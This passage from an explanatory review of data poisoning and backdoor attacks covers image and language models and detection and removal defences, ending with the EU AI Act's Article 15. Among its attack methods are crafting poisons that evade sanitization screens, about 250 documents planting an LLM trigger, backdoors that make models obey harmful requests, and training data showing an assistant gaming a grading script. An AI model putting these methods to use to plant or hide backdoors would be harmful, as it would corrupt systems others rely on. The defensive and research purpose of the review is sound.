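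Feature collision does far worse than gradient matching when the developer trains a deep network from scratch. With pixel values changed by up to 16 levels in 1% of CIFAR-10's pictures, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time on an 18-layer network, while feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time. Gradient matching also leaves less of a trace. Feature collision places the features of the poisoned pictures next to the target's, but Geiping and colleagues found that the features of their gradient-matching pictures were spread out much like those of clean ones.

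The attack still depends on knowing roughly what kind of network the developer will train. On a benchmark that limited changes to 8 levels, it succeeded 45% of the time on the type of network used to compute the changes, but only 8% on an older design, VGG11. Computing the changes on several designs at once raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, whose models the attacker could not inspect, the trained model ranked the wrong label first in one run out of five, even with a limit of 32 levels.

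### Visible, faint and warped triggers

Feature collision and gradient matching usually change the answer for one chosen picture, whereas a backdoor works on any input that contains the trigger.

The first triggers were easy to see. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to read a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign. The backdoor lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary signs by less than 1%. It partly persisted when they retrained the network on Swedish signs, where the trigger lowered accuracy by 25% on average. But anyone who looked through the poisoned training pictures would have seen both the note and the wrong label.

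Later attackers blended a faint pattern into the whole picture, or added stripes or a fake reflection. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) instead bends the picture slightly along a fixed, smooth field, as if it were printed on rubber, so every pixel value still comes from the original scene. The table shows how often people misjudged pictures in the paper's test.

| Trigger | Altered pictures judged genuine | Genuine pictures judged altered |
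| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| Warp | 38.6% | 17.4% |

People noticed triggers spread over the whole picture as a blended pattern, stripes or a reflection more often than they noticed a patch. A warp was much harder to spot, though people still caught about three in five warped pictures. On CIFAR-10, the warped trigger worked 99.6% of the time, and the network classified 94% of clean pictures correctly.

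Nguyen and Tran assumed that the attacker controls training. They applied a chosen warping field to 10% of the pictures and gave them the label the attacker wanted, then warped another 20% in random ways and kept their correct labels. Without this second group, the network learned to recognise small traces of the processing instead of the warp, which made the backdoor easier to find.

Triggers for language models vary in the same way. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fixed strings, such as the letters "cf" added to a sentence, from triggers that depend on a property of the text, such as its grammatical structure. Grammatical triggers are harder for a defender to find by searching the data for repeated strings, because the words may be different each time.

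### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

A backdoor stays inactive in an accuracy test unless the test data contains the trigger. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared a backdoor with plain mislabelling on handwritten digits. For the backdoor, they added a trigger, a white square of 3 × 3 pixels, to 5% of 8,000 training pictures and labelled those pictures "0". For the mislabelling, they gave 5% of the pictures random wrong labels. The first two models in the table are linear, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

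| Model | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success | Accuracy, wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 90.10% | 98.6% | 87.65% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 83.30% | 99.6% | 81.25% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.80% | 100% | 94.20% |

Logistic regression classified one more picture out of 2,000 correctly with the backdoor than without it. The wrong labels lowered its accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, a drop that a developer with an earlier score to compare might notice. The random forest's accuracy fell by only 0.75 points even with 20% of the labels wrong, so an accuracy test can miss crude mislabelling as well.

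### About 250 documents at every model size

Poisoning 5% of the data would be impractical for a large language model, whose training set may hold hundreds of billions of tokens. Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training models from scratch.

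Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained separate models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

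The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, since the text is then noticeably garbled.

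The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. At the standard ratio, the 13-billion-parameter model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest model, yet it needed no more poisoned documents. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. In the largest training set, that is

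420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%,

or about one token in 620,000. By comparison, the share of Dolma that an attacker could reach through Wikipedia, on the 2023 estimate, is about 1,700 times as large.

Anyone who opened one of these documents would notice the half page of random tokens, but the documents are hard to find because there are so few of them. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would hold about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 100,000 would have about a 15% chance of including a poisoned one. A filter that looked for gibberish might catch them all, but it would miss a backdoor whose documents read normally.

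Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned records, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 records to 100,000.

Such a backdoor might not reach the public. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the safety training that companies apply before release. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might take more documents. The largest model they tested is small by current standards, so applying the result to today's leading models is an extrapolation.

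### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A poisoned record can also contain nothing that a reader or a filter would object to. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which one language model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of numbers and use them to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

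Cloud and colleagues could not find the trait in the number lists, even when they asked other language models to look for it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) argues that the lists contain no meaning to find. The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, but only through accidental connections inside the network. The student has the same connections, so learning to pick the same numbers also moves it towards loving cats.

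To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the parameters of the teacher and the student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the trait. Their account also explains why Cloud and colleagues' method needs a teacher and student that start out as the same model.

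Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the standing instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when there were no instructions, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead.

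However, this may not be just an artefact of LoRA. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a related effect with full fine-tuning, though it faded in most runs as training went on. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, passed hidden preferences between different model families. Unlike Souly and colleagues, they found that the share of poisoned records mattered more than their number.

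### Poison that needs clean data

Mixing in clean data normally weakens a poison or makes no difference, but Clarke and colleagues found cases where the poison had little or no effect until they added clean data.

In the main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 number lists for prompts from a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. A second student was trained on the same lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. This student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the extra training does not explain the result.

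The likely reason is that every poisoned record contains both the number task and the name, so those records don't show which of the two goes with German. The student mostly learns to associate German with the number task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation, so the German doesn't appear there. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

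Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model. The share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the name is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the name. The task takes up far more of each record than the name does, so a is much smaller than c.

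With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned records alone. Adding 100,000 clean records with the same task raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated records leaves it at 3%. The experiment supported the last point, since replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero.

The effect also occurs in image networks, so it does not depend on hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained an image network on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the label "7", along with correctly labelled digits of other classes. The patch made the network read a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

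The effect was weaker with harmful behaviour. The poisoned records showed an assistant gaming a task's scoring rule after being instructed that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that instruction, a model trained on these records alone gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time, against 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training records were clean, the rate was 15.7%, and there was no clear increase under an ordinary instruction.

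A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore approve records that plant a backdoor when mixed with the rest of the data. No one knows how often this happens outside the laboratory. Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small language models and LoRA. The German backdoor needed at least about 500 poisoned records, no matter how much clean data they added. Their formula also does not explain why one of the models learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data at all.

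## Screening training data and trained models

A developer who collects training data can check the records for poison when they arrive and again before training on them. The developer can also look for poison in the features of a model trained on the records and in the finished model. Someone who downloads a finished model can usually examine only the model.

### Recording where data came from

A record's origin is useful evidence because it does not depend on how the record looks. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected pictures from 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned pictures that had slightly altered pixels and correct labels.

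Some large picture datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and put new pictures at the old addresses. According to a study that Han and colleagues cite, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, or about 40,000 pictures. A publisher can guard against this by storing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the picture's file changes. Anyone who downloads the picture later can recompute the hash and discard the picture if the two hashes differ. This does not help if the attacker's picture was already there when the publisher computed the hash.

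Records of origin also help after an attack, because a developer who finds one poisoned picture can recheck everything from the same contributor. Developers can also use these records to choose the clean reference data that many screens need. Mistakes in that choice can do serious harm, as one detector did worse than guessing when just one of its 100 reference pictures was poisoned.

### Strength against detectability

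The simplest screen rejects records that lie far from the rest, which limits the damage each poisoned record can do. Suppose a model estimates an average from 99 legitimate values of 10. An attacker can raise the estimate to 11 by adding a single value of 110. If the screen rejects everything above 15, the attacker needs about 25 values of 15 to get the same result. Each of these values passes the screen, but together they make up a fifth of the data.

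Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied this trade-off in attacks on LASSO, a method that fits a linear model while choosing which features to use. An existing attack moved each poisoned record in whatever direction did the most damage, until it reached the edge of the allowed range. The resulting records were often so extreme that a basic outlier test could find them. Frederickson and colleagues therefore had the attacker maximise

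W(x) − φΛ(x),

where W is the damage that record x does, Λ measures how easily a screen would notice it, and φ sets how much the attacker cares about being noticed. In the version they tested, Λ is zero while the record stays within a chosen distance of a legitimate one, and infinite beyond that. An attacker who guesses the defender's threshold can choose a slightly smaller distance and get the most damaging record that still passes.

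In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang took a similar approach and evaded several common screens, partly by placing poisoned records close together so that none looked isolated. Screens for training data therefore need testing against informed attackers, just as detectors for altered inputs do. Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that AI models can also write harmful training data that passes a safety screen.

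### Screening with a few known poisons

A developer who has already confirmed a few poisoned records can search for similar ones. The detector in *SAGE* uses a network trained on a separate dataset to turn each picture into a list of features. It then compares the picture with a small set of examples that an expert has marked as clean or poisoned. The suspicion score is

score = Σ gⱼ e^(τsⱼ) / Σ e^(τsⱼ),

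where sⱼ is the picture's similarity to example j, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and τ sets how strongly the closest examples dominate. Suppose τ is 13, and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to two poisoned examples and 0.6 to 20 clean ones. Each poisoned example then counts about 49 times as much as a clean one, so the score is about 0.83. The detector removes anything that scores 0.5 or more.

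Han and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000, using only two known poisons and two clean pictures from each of the ten classes. The attacks were feature collision, gradient matching and a third clean-label method, each at three budgets. On average, the detector found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every setting, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Between 35% and 51% of the pictures it removed were clean, but these made up only about 1% of the training set or less. EPIC, an older defence, did equally well against gradient matching at a budget of 16 levels, but it removed about 20,000 pictures, compared with 900 for the detector.

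The method worked less well on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, where it found 126 of 250 poisons. Against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, it cut the attacks' success rate from around 90% to between 13% and 46%. Han and colleagues did not test attackers who try to evade the method, for example by making their poisoned pictures less alike. Someone must also find the first two poisons, so the method is probably most useful after a known incident.

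### Looking for groups in a model's features

A developer who has no known examples of poisoned data can train a model on the suspect data and examine the model's features. If the model has learned a backdoor, pictures with the trigger may form a separate group within the class that the attacker chose.

Spectral signatures, a method that Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry published in 2018, subtracts a class's average features from those of each picture in the class, then finds the direction in which the features vary most. It scores each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender removes the pictures with the highest scores.

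Suppose 100 pictures carry the label "dog", and ten of them are poisoned. The model has two features, each with a variance of 1 among clean pictures, and the trigger raises the second feature by 6. The class average for that feature rises by 0.6, so the clean pictures lie 0.6 below it on average and the poisoned ones 5.4 above it. The variance of the second feature is

1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 4.24,

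compared with 1 for the first feature, so the method measures distance along the second. The average score is 1 + 0.6² = 1.36 for clean pictures and 1 + 5.4² = 30.16 for poisoned ones, which makes them easy to separate.

If only one picture in 1,000 were poisoned, the variance would be 1.04. A harmless difference, such as indoor versus outdoor backgrounds, could easily produce more variance than that, and the method would then score pictures by their backgrounds. A later method, SPECTRE, reduces this problem by estimating the normal variation and rescaling the features to even it out.

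Activation clustering instead divides each class's features into two groups and flags the smaller one. In the example, it would probably separate the ten poisoned pictures from the 90 clean ones. But it can also divide a clean class into two groups, such as puppies and adult dogs, so a small group doesn't prove poisoning. Attackers can also make the groups harder to separate by adding pictures that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels.

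*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector meant to remove the harmless differences before looking for a group. The detector, also called SCR, uses 30 pictures from each class that the developer knows are clean. For each suspect picture, it finds the weighted average of the clean pictures' features that is closest to the suspect picture's features, and subtracts it. For example, clean pictures of dogs on grass largely account for the features of a new picture of a dog on grass, so little remains after the subtraction. If the new picture also contains a trigger, the trigger's effect remains because the clean pictures do not share it.

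An unusual clean picture can also leave a large remainder. SCR therefore looks for classes in which many remainders point in the same direction, and removes only the pictures in those classes that lie far along that direction. When Yang and colleagues skipped the check for such classes, the average false positive rate rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%. When they used the size of the remainder instead of its direction, the detection rate on CIFAR-100 fell from 99.9% to 16%.

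The table compares SCR with the best of eight older detectors on each dataset, averaged over the attacks.

| Pictures | Attacks tested | Poison found by SCR | Clean pictures flagged by SCR | Poison found by the best older detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.7% | 1.96% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 99.9% | 0.43% | 68.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 99.8% | 0.23% | 87.0% |

SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned pictures in each of these tests and removed nothing from the original clean datasets. In models retrained on the remaining data, the backdoors worked less than 1% of the time on average, and overall accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of a model trained on clean data.

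Even a screening method with a low false positive rate can remove many clean pictures when poison is rare. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, SCR removed about 491 of the 500 poisoned pictures and about 505 clean ones. At its highest false positive rate, 5.94%, it removed about 2,900 clean pictures. SCR removes pictures only from the classes it flags, and each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000, so that run may have discarded more than half of one class.

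SCR assumes that the attacker has chosen a single target class. The number of clean reference pictures it needs grows with the number of classes, from 300 for CIFAR-10 to 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. The detection rates in the table are for attacks published before SCR existed, so an attacker who has studied SCR might do better.

### Adding noise to each picture

Methods that look for groups can work poorly when some classes are much larger than others, as they often are in medical data. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) judge each picture separately instead. A trigger has to work reliably, so random noise should change the model's output less on a poisoned picture than on a clean one, and their detector uses this difference.

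The developer first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data. The detector, RPP, then adds noise to each picture three times, records the largest change in any label's probability each time, and averages the three changes to get a score. If noise changes the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.55, and no other label changes more, the score is 0.40. A poisoned picture whose probability stays near 0.99 might score 0.01. RPP treats low scores as suspicious and sets its threshold from the lowest scores in a clean reference set.

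The table shows results for CIFAR-10 when the largest class had either 2 or 100 times as many pictures as the small classes. Each cell gives the share of poisoned pictures found, then the share of clean pictures flagged. Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor.

| Attack | Imbalance | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | RPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 2 | 55.6% / 1.2% | 56.1% / 16.1% | 96.7% / 3.2% |
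| BadNets | 100 | 29.7% / 5.3% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 100% / 9.2% |
| WaNet | 2 | 60.0% / 8.2% | 58.3% / 6.7% | 90.6% / 8.8% |
| WaNet | 100 | 30.6% / 5.5% | 32.5% / 6.8% | 70.3% / 24.9% |
| Narcissus | 2 | 8.3% / 7.7% | 3.6% / 21.6% | 95.6% / 16.9% |
| Narcissus | 100 | 0% / 1.2% | 0% / 0% | 67.4% / 18.7% |

Results for the older methods depend heavily on the setup. Activation clustering found almost none of the Narcissus poison here, but in tests by Han and colleagues it cut that attack's success rate from 91% to 4%.

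Lin and colleagues call RPP "certified" because they prove two things about it. One is that the false positive rate is at most α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference pictures and α is a rate that the developer chooses. With 100 pictures and an α of 5%, the limit is about 6%. The measured rate was as high as 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet, which is too far above the limit to be chance. The proof requires the clean pictures under inspection to behave like the reference pictures. They may not, because the preliminary model was trained on the pictures under inspection and is probably more stable on them.

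The other result guarantees detection when the trigger's ℓ2 length is at least

σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)).

Here σ is the size of the noise, p is the probability of the attacker's label with the trigger, p̄ is the upper limit on that probability for a noisy picture without the trigger, and Φ⁻¹ converts probabilities to positions on a bell curve. The weak point is ζ, an upper limit on the poisoned picture's score. Lin and colleagues cannot measure ζ, so they derive a value from the clean reference scores, as they do for the detection threshold. But RPP catches any poisoned picture that scores below the threshold, so this choice comes close to assuming that the picture will be caught. The measured detection rates are better evidence for RPP than the certificate is.

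RPP was also tested against attackers who knew how it works. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, triggers of length 0.8 or more worked more than 95% of the time in one test, but shorter ones only about 20% of the time. To make a short trigger reliable, the attacker had to poison 10% of the data. RPP still caught 99.7% of these poisoned pictures when the classes were equal in size, though it also flagged 16% of clean pictures. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the small ones, it caught only 46.5% of the poisoned pictures and flagged 23% of the clean ones.

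### Reconstructing a trigger from the finished model

A defender who has only the finished model can search for a change that acts like a trigger. For each label, Neural Cleanse (2019) looks for the smallest single change that makes the model assign that label to many different pictures. It measures size by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. A backdoor creates a shortcut to one label, so the change for that label should be unusually small.

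Suppose a model recognises ten digits. The smallest changes for nine of them have sizes between 92 and 108, but the change for "7" has a size of 14, which suggests a backdoor that targets "7". The pattern found for "7" may also resemble the trigger.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Neural Cleanse works well on patches but can miss blended patterns and warps, which spread the change over the whole picture. Among more recent methods, FeatureRE searches for the trigger's effect on the model's internal features, and UNICORN searches both the picture and the features. Even clean models can have universal perturbations that change most answers, and this ordinary weakness can mislead all of these methods.

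### Searching language models for triggers

In language models, a search for a planted trigger may similarly find a jailbreak instead, a piece of text that gets the model to ignore its safety training. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test such searches in *ToxScreen*. In their tests, the defender can see the model's weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison.

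The simplest search was the most successful. It added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. Three more sophisticated searches, which used the model's gradient, never found the trigger and produced general jailbreaks instead.

This result overstates what a defender could do, because Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the list of tokens. A real defender could try every token in the vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, so the method soon becomes impractical for longer triggers. Some backdoors also have triggers with no fixed wording, such as one that made a model write negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up.

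A high success rate does not prove that a token is a trigger either, since 97% of random tokens produced the unwanted behaviour in one model. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the model's parameters and a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Planted triggers usually weakened this effect more than jailbreaks did, so the measurement let them remove most false candidates and keep nearly all of the real triggers.

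Hiding a backdoor can make it weaker. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to match the original model closely on inputs without the trigger. The average success rate of backdoors meant to stop a model refusing harmful requests fell from about 39% to 9%. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative survived better, with a success rate of about 68%, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the training had badly damaged.

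### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who controls the training process or the final weights has more options than one who can only add data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such an attacker can sometimes hide a backdoor from every test whose running time does not grow too quickly with the size of the model.

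One theorem applies to any classifier when the defender can only send inputs and see outputs. If standard digital signatures are secure, an attacker can add a backdoor so that no efficient test can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. With a secret key, the attacker can then change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

Another theorem applies even when the defender has the model's weights and the training data, but it covers only certain networks with a single layer of randomly chosen features. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as most cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. This also limits what tests of robustness can establish, because a model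 could have an adversarial example for every input and still look identical to a robust one.

Choudhary and colleagues extend this kind of result to common image networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their attacker changes the weights of a trained network and adds random noise to hide the change. They prove that telling this network apart from a clean copy with similar noise is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy measurements. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve the relevant cases of this problem. The proof also assumes that the original network is confident enough that the noise doesn't change its answers.

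In experiments, three trigger-reconstruction methods did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 means guessing. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time, but the network was 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the clean version. A user who knew the original accuracy might notice the larger drops.

The theorem compares the backdoored network with a noisy clean copy, so someone who has the original weights could still detect tampering by checking whether they have changed. A platform could also reject every model with this kind of noise, although it would reject some harmless ones. Because the proof concerns what happens as networks grow, it does not establish how much work it would take to find a backdoor in a network of a particular size.

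### Backdoors planted only through labels

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a result that favours the defender. It assumes that the rule deciding which inputs trigger a backdoor affects training only through the examples' labels. The attacker can choose a complicated rule and keep it secret, but the model still has to learn it from those examples.

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker, of the same kind, can run the same training and get a model that also recognises the triggers. If the attacker's training produces an error rate of at most 5% on both triggers and other inputs, the defender's will too. A defender could not reconstruct a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, but the attacker could not plant such a rule by training either, because training is an efficient algorithm.

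Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. One rule depended on whether the number at a secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. The other rule used secret weights for all 16 numbers, in a way that resembles encryption. Accuracy on this rule stayed close to 50% for both sides, which is what guessing would give.

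The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. The defender may not need many, since Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with about 250 documents. But a defender who has never seen the attack may have none. When Kaneko used an existing method to find likely triggers, reconstruction worked well for backdoors that required one or two particular strings. For backdoors that required ten strings at once, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also does not cover attacks that hide information in the inputs themselves, such as pictures optimised to plant a secret rule.

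These results do not conflict, because the attackers control different things and the defenders start with different information.

| What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the proof establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The finished model | Inputs and outputs only | No efficient test can find an input where the original and altered models differ |
| The random numbers used in training | Weights and training data of certain one-layer networks | No efficient test can tell whether there is a backdoor |
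| The weights of a common image network | The weights | No efficient test can distinguish the network from a noisy clean copy |
| The labels of training examples | The weights and enough labelled examples of the trigger | The defender can reconstruct the trigger rule |

Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought that poisoned data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because methods such as spectral signatures can find the traces it leaves. Kaneko proves that a secret rule is no harder to reconstruct than to plant once the examples are available, but does not prove that a defender can always find those traces.

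### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits of the result, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 60. The program adds 60 to 27 and gets 87, subtracts 60 from 45 and gets 85, then adds 87 and 85 to get 72, the correct answer. Each calculation has a 15% chance of error, so all three are correct at least 55% of the time. The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer,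 which is very likely to be right.

The user never has to find out which inputs fail. Similarly, when an input might contain a trigger, a defender can combine a suspect model's outputs on random inputs that the attacker did not choose, instead of running the model on the original input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this kind of approach works when the correct outputs are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. For another group of tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, they prove that a defender can produce a whole clean model. These guarantees depend on the structure of the task and require no assumptions about the suspect model.

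Image recognition has no known structure of this kind. Nobody knows how to replace a picture of a panda with several random pictures whose labels combine to give "panda", so the proofs do not yet provide a way to clean an ordinary image network.

More general methods work less reliably. Adding noise to an input can disrupt a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is. Choudhary and colleagues planted backdoors in several networks, and further training on clean data made the backdoors less successful in some of them, but not consistently. Hughes and colleagues deleted parts of language models. Removing half of the attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a text, cut the average success rate of backdoors designed to prevent refusals from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter.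 When they removed 90% of the parts, the backdoors that made the tone negative worked more often than before.

A customer who pays someone else to train a model can also ask for a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues explained in 2022 that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since manipulating these alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training itself. The proof also helps only when the customer can specify the algorithm in advance instead of relying on the trainer's expertise to choose it.

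## Deciding how much a trustworthy system should rely on detection

Every screen and detector misses some attacks, so the developer of a safety-critical system has to decide in advance what will happen when one gets through.

### What goes wrong when nobody notices

A well-designed system includes fallbacks for its mistakes. If a car's camera fails, the car can slow down, and if a scan is unreadable, a doctor can order another. But these fallbacks start only once the problem is detected. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes anomaly detectors that can warn the operators, start a fail-safe policy and pass the suspicious example to a person. An undetected attack triggers none of these responses, because the wrong answer it produces looks like any other answer.

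A model's confidence is a poor substitute for a detector. GoogLeNet was far more confident when it labeled the altered panda image a "gibbon" than when it correctly labeled the original. A rule that sent every answer below 90% confidence to a person would have sent the correct answer for review and accepted the wrong one.

Attacks also make measured accuracy a poor guide to how a system will behave in use, because an attacker can concentrate errors where they do the most harm, while ordinary errors are scattered. Suppose a network reads 98% of road signs correctly, and an attacker alters one sign in 100,000 so that the network always misreads it. Overall accuracy falls from 98% to 97.999%, a change too small for routine monitoring to detect. But if 5,000 cars with this network pass the altered sign each day, all of them misread it, compared with about 100 at an ordinary sign.

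Attackers can also repeat an attack that nobody has noticed. Cinà and colleagues therefore recommend continuous monitoring, so that a defender who spots an attack early can look for its cause and limit the damage from later attacks.

### A stop sign with a note on it

Gu and colleagues built a network that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a sticky note on it. A carmaker that bought this network and tested it on ordinary signs would probably have approved it.

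Suppose a car with this network approaches such a sign at 50 km/h. The control software receives "speed limit", so it doesn't brake. With half a second of delay and firm braking (5 m/s²), the car needs about 26 metres to stop, so an alarm must come at least that far before the sign. The car travels only 0.4 metres in the 30 milliseconds that a detector such as the response-profile detector takes to run on a fast processor.

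False alarms are a bigger problem. If a car's camera takes 30 pictures a second, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will raise a false alarm every 3.3 seconds on average. Even a rate of one in 100,000 would produce about one an hour. The car could wait for several flagged pictures in a row before reacting, but consecutive pictures look alike, so a harmless oddity that triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger several.

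Other sources of information may be more useful than a better detector. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest comparing images from a car's cameras, because an altered image may be inconsistent across them. That would not help much against a sticky note on a stop sign, since the note would appear in every camera's image. However, a stored map that lists a stop sign at the junction would contradict the network's output, and the attacker cannot change the map with a sticky note. Maps go out of date, so the car would sometimes slow down for a sign that is no longer there.

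### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act names data poisoning and adversarial examples in its rules for high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as biometric identification, and AI safety components in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

The key provision, paragraph 5 of Article 15 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page), requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The paragraph lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. A summary above the article mentions only prevention, but it has no legal force.

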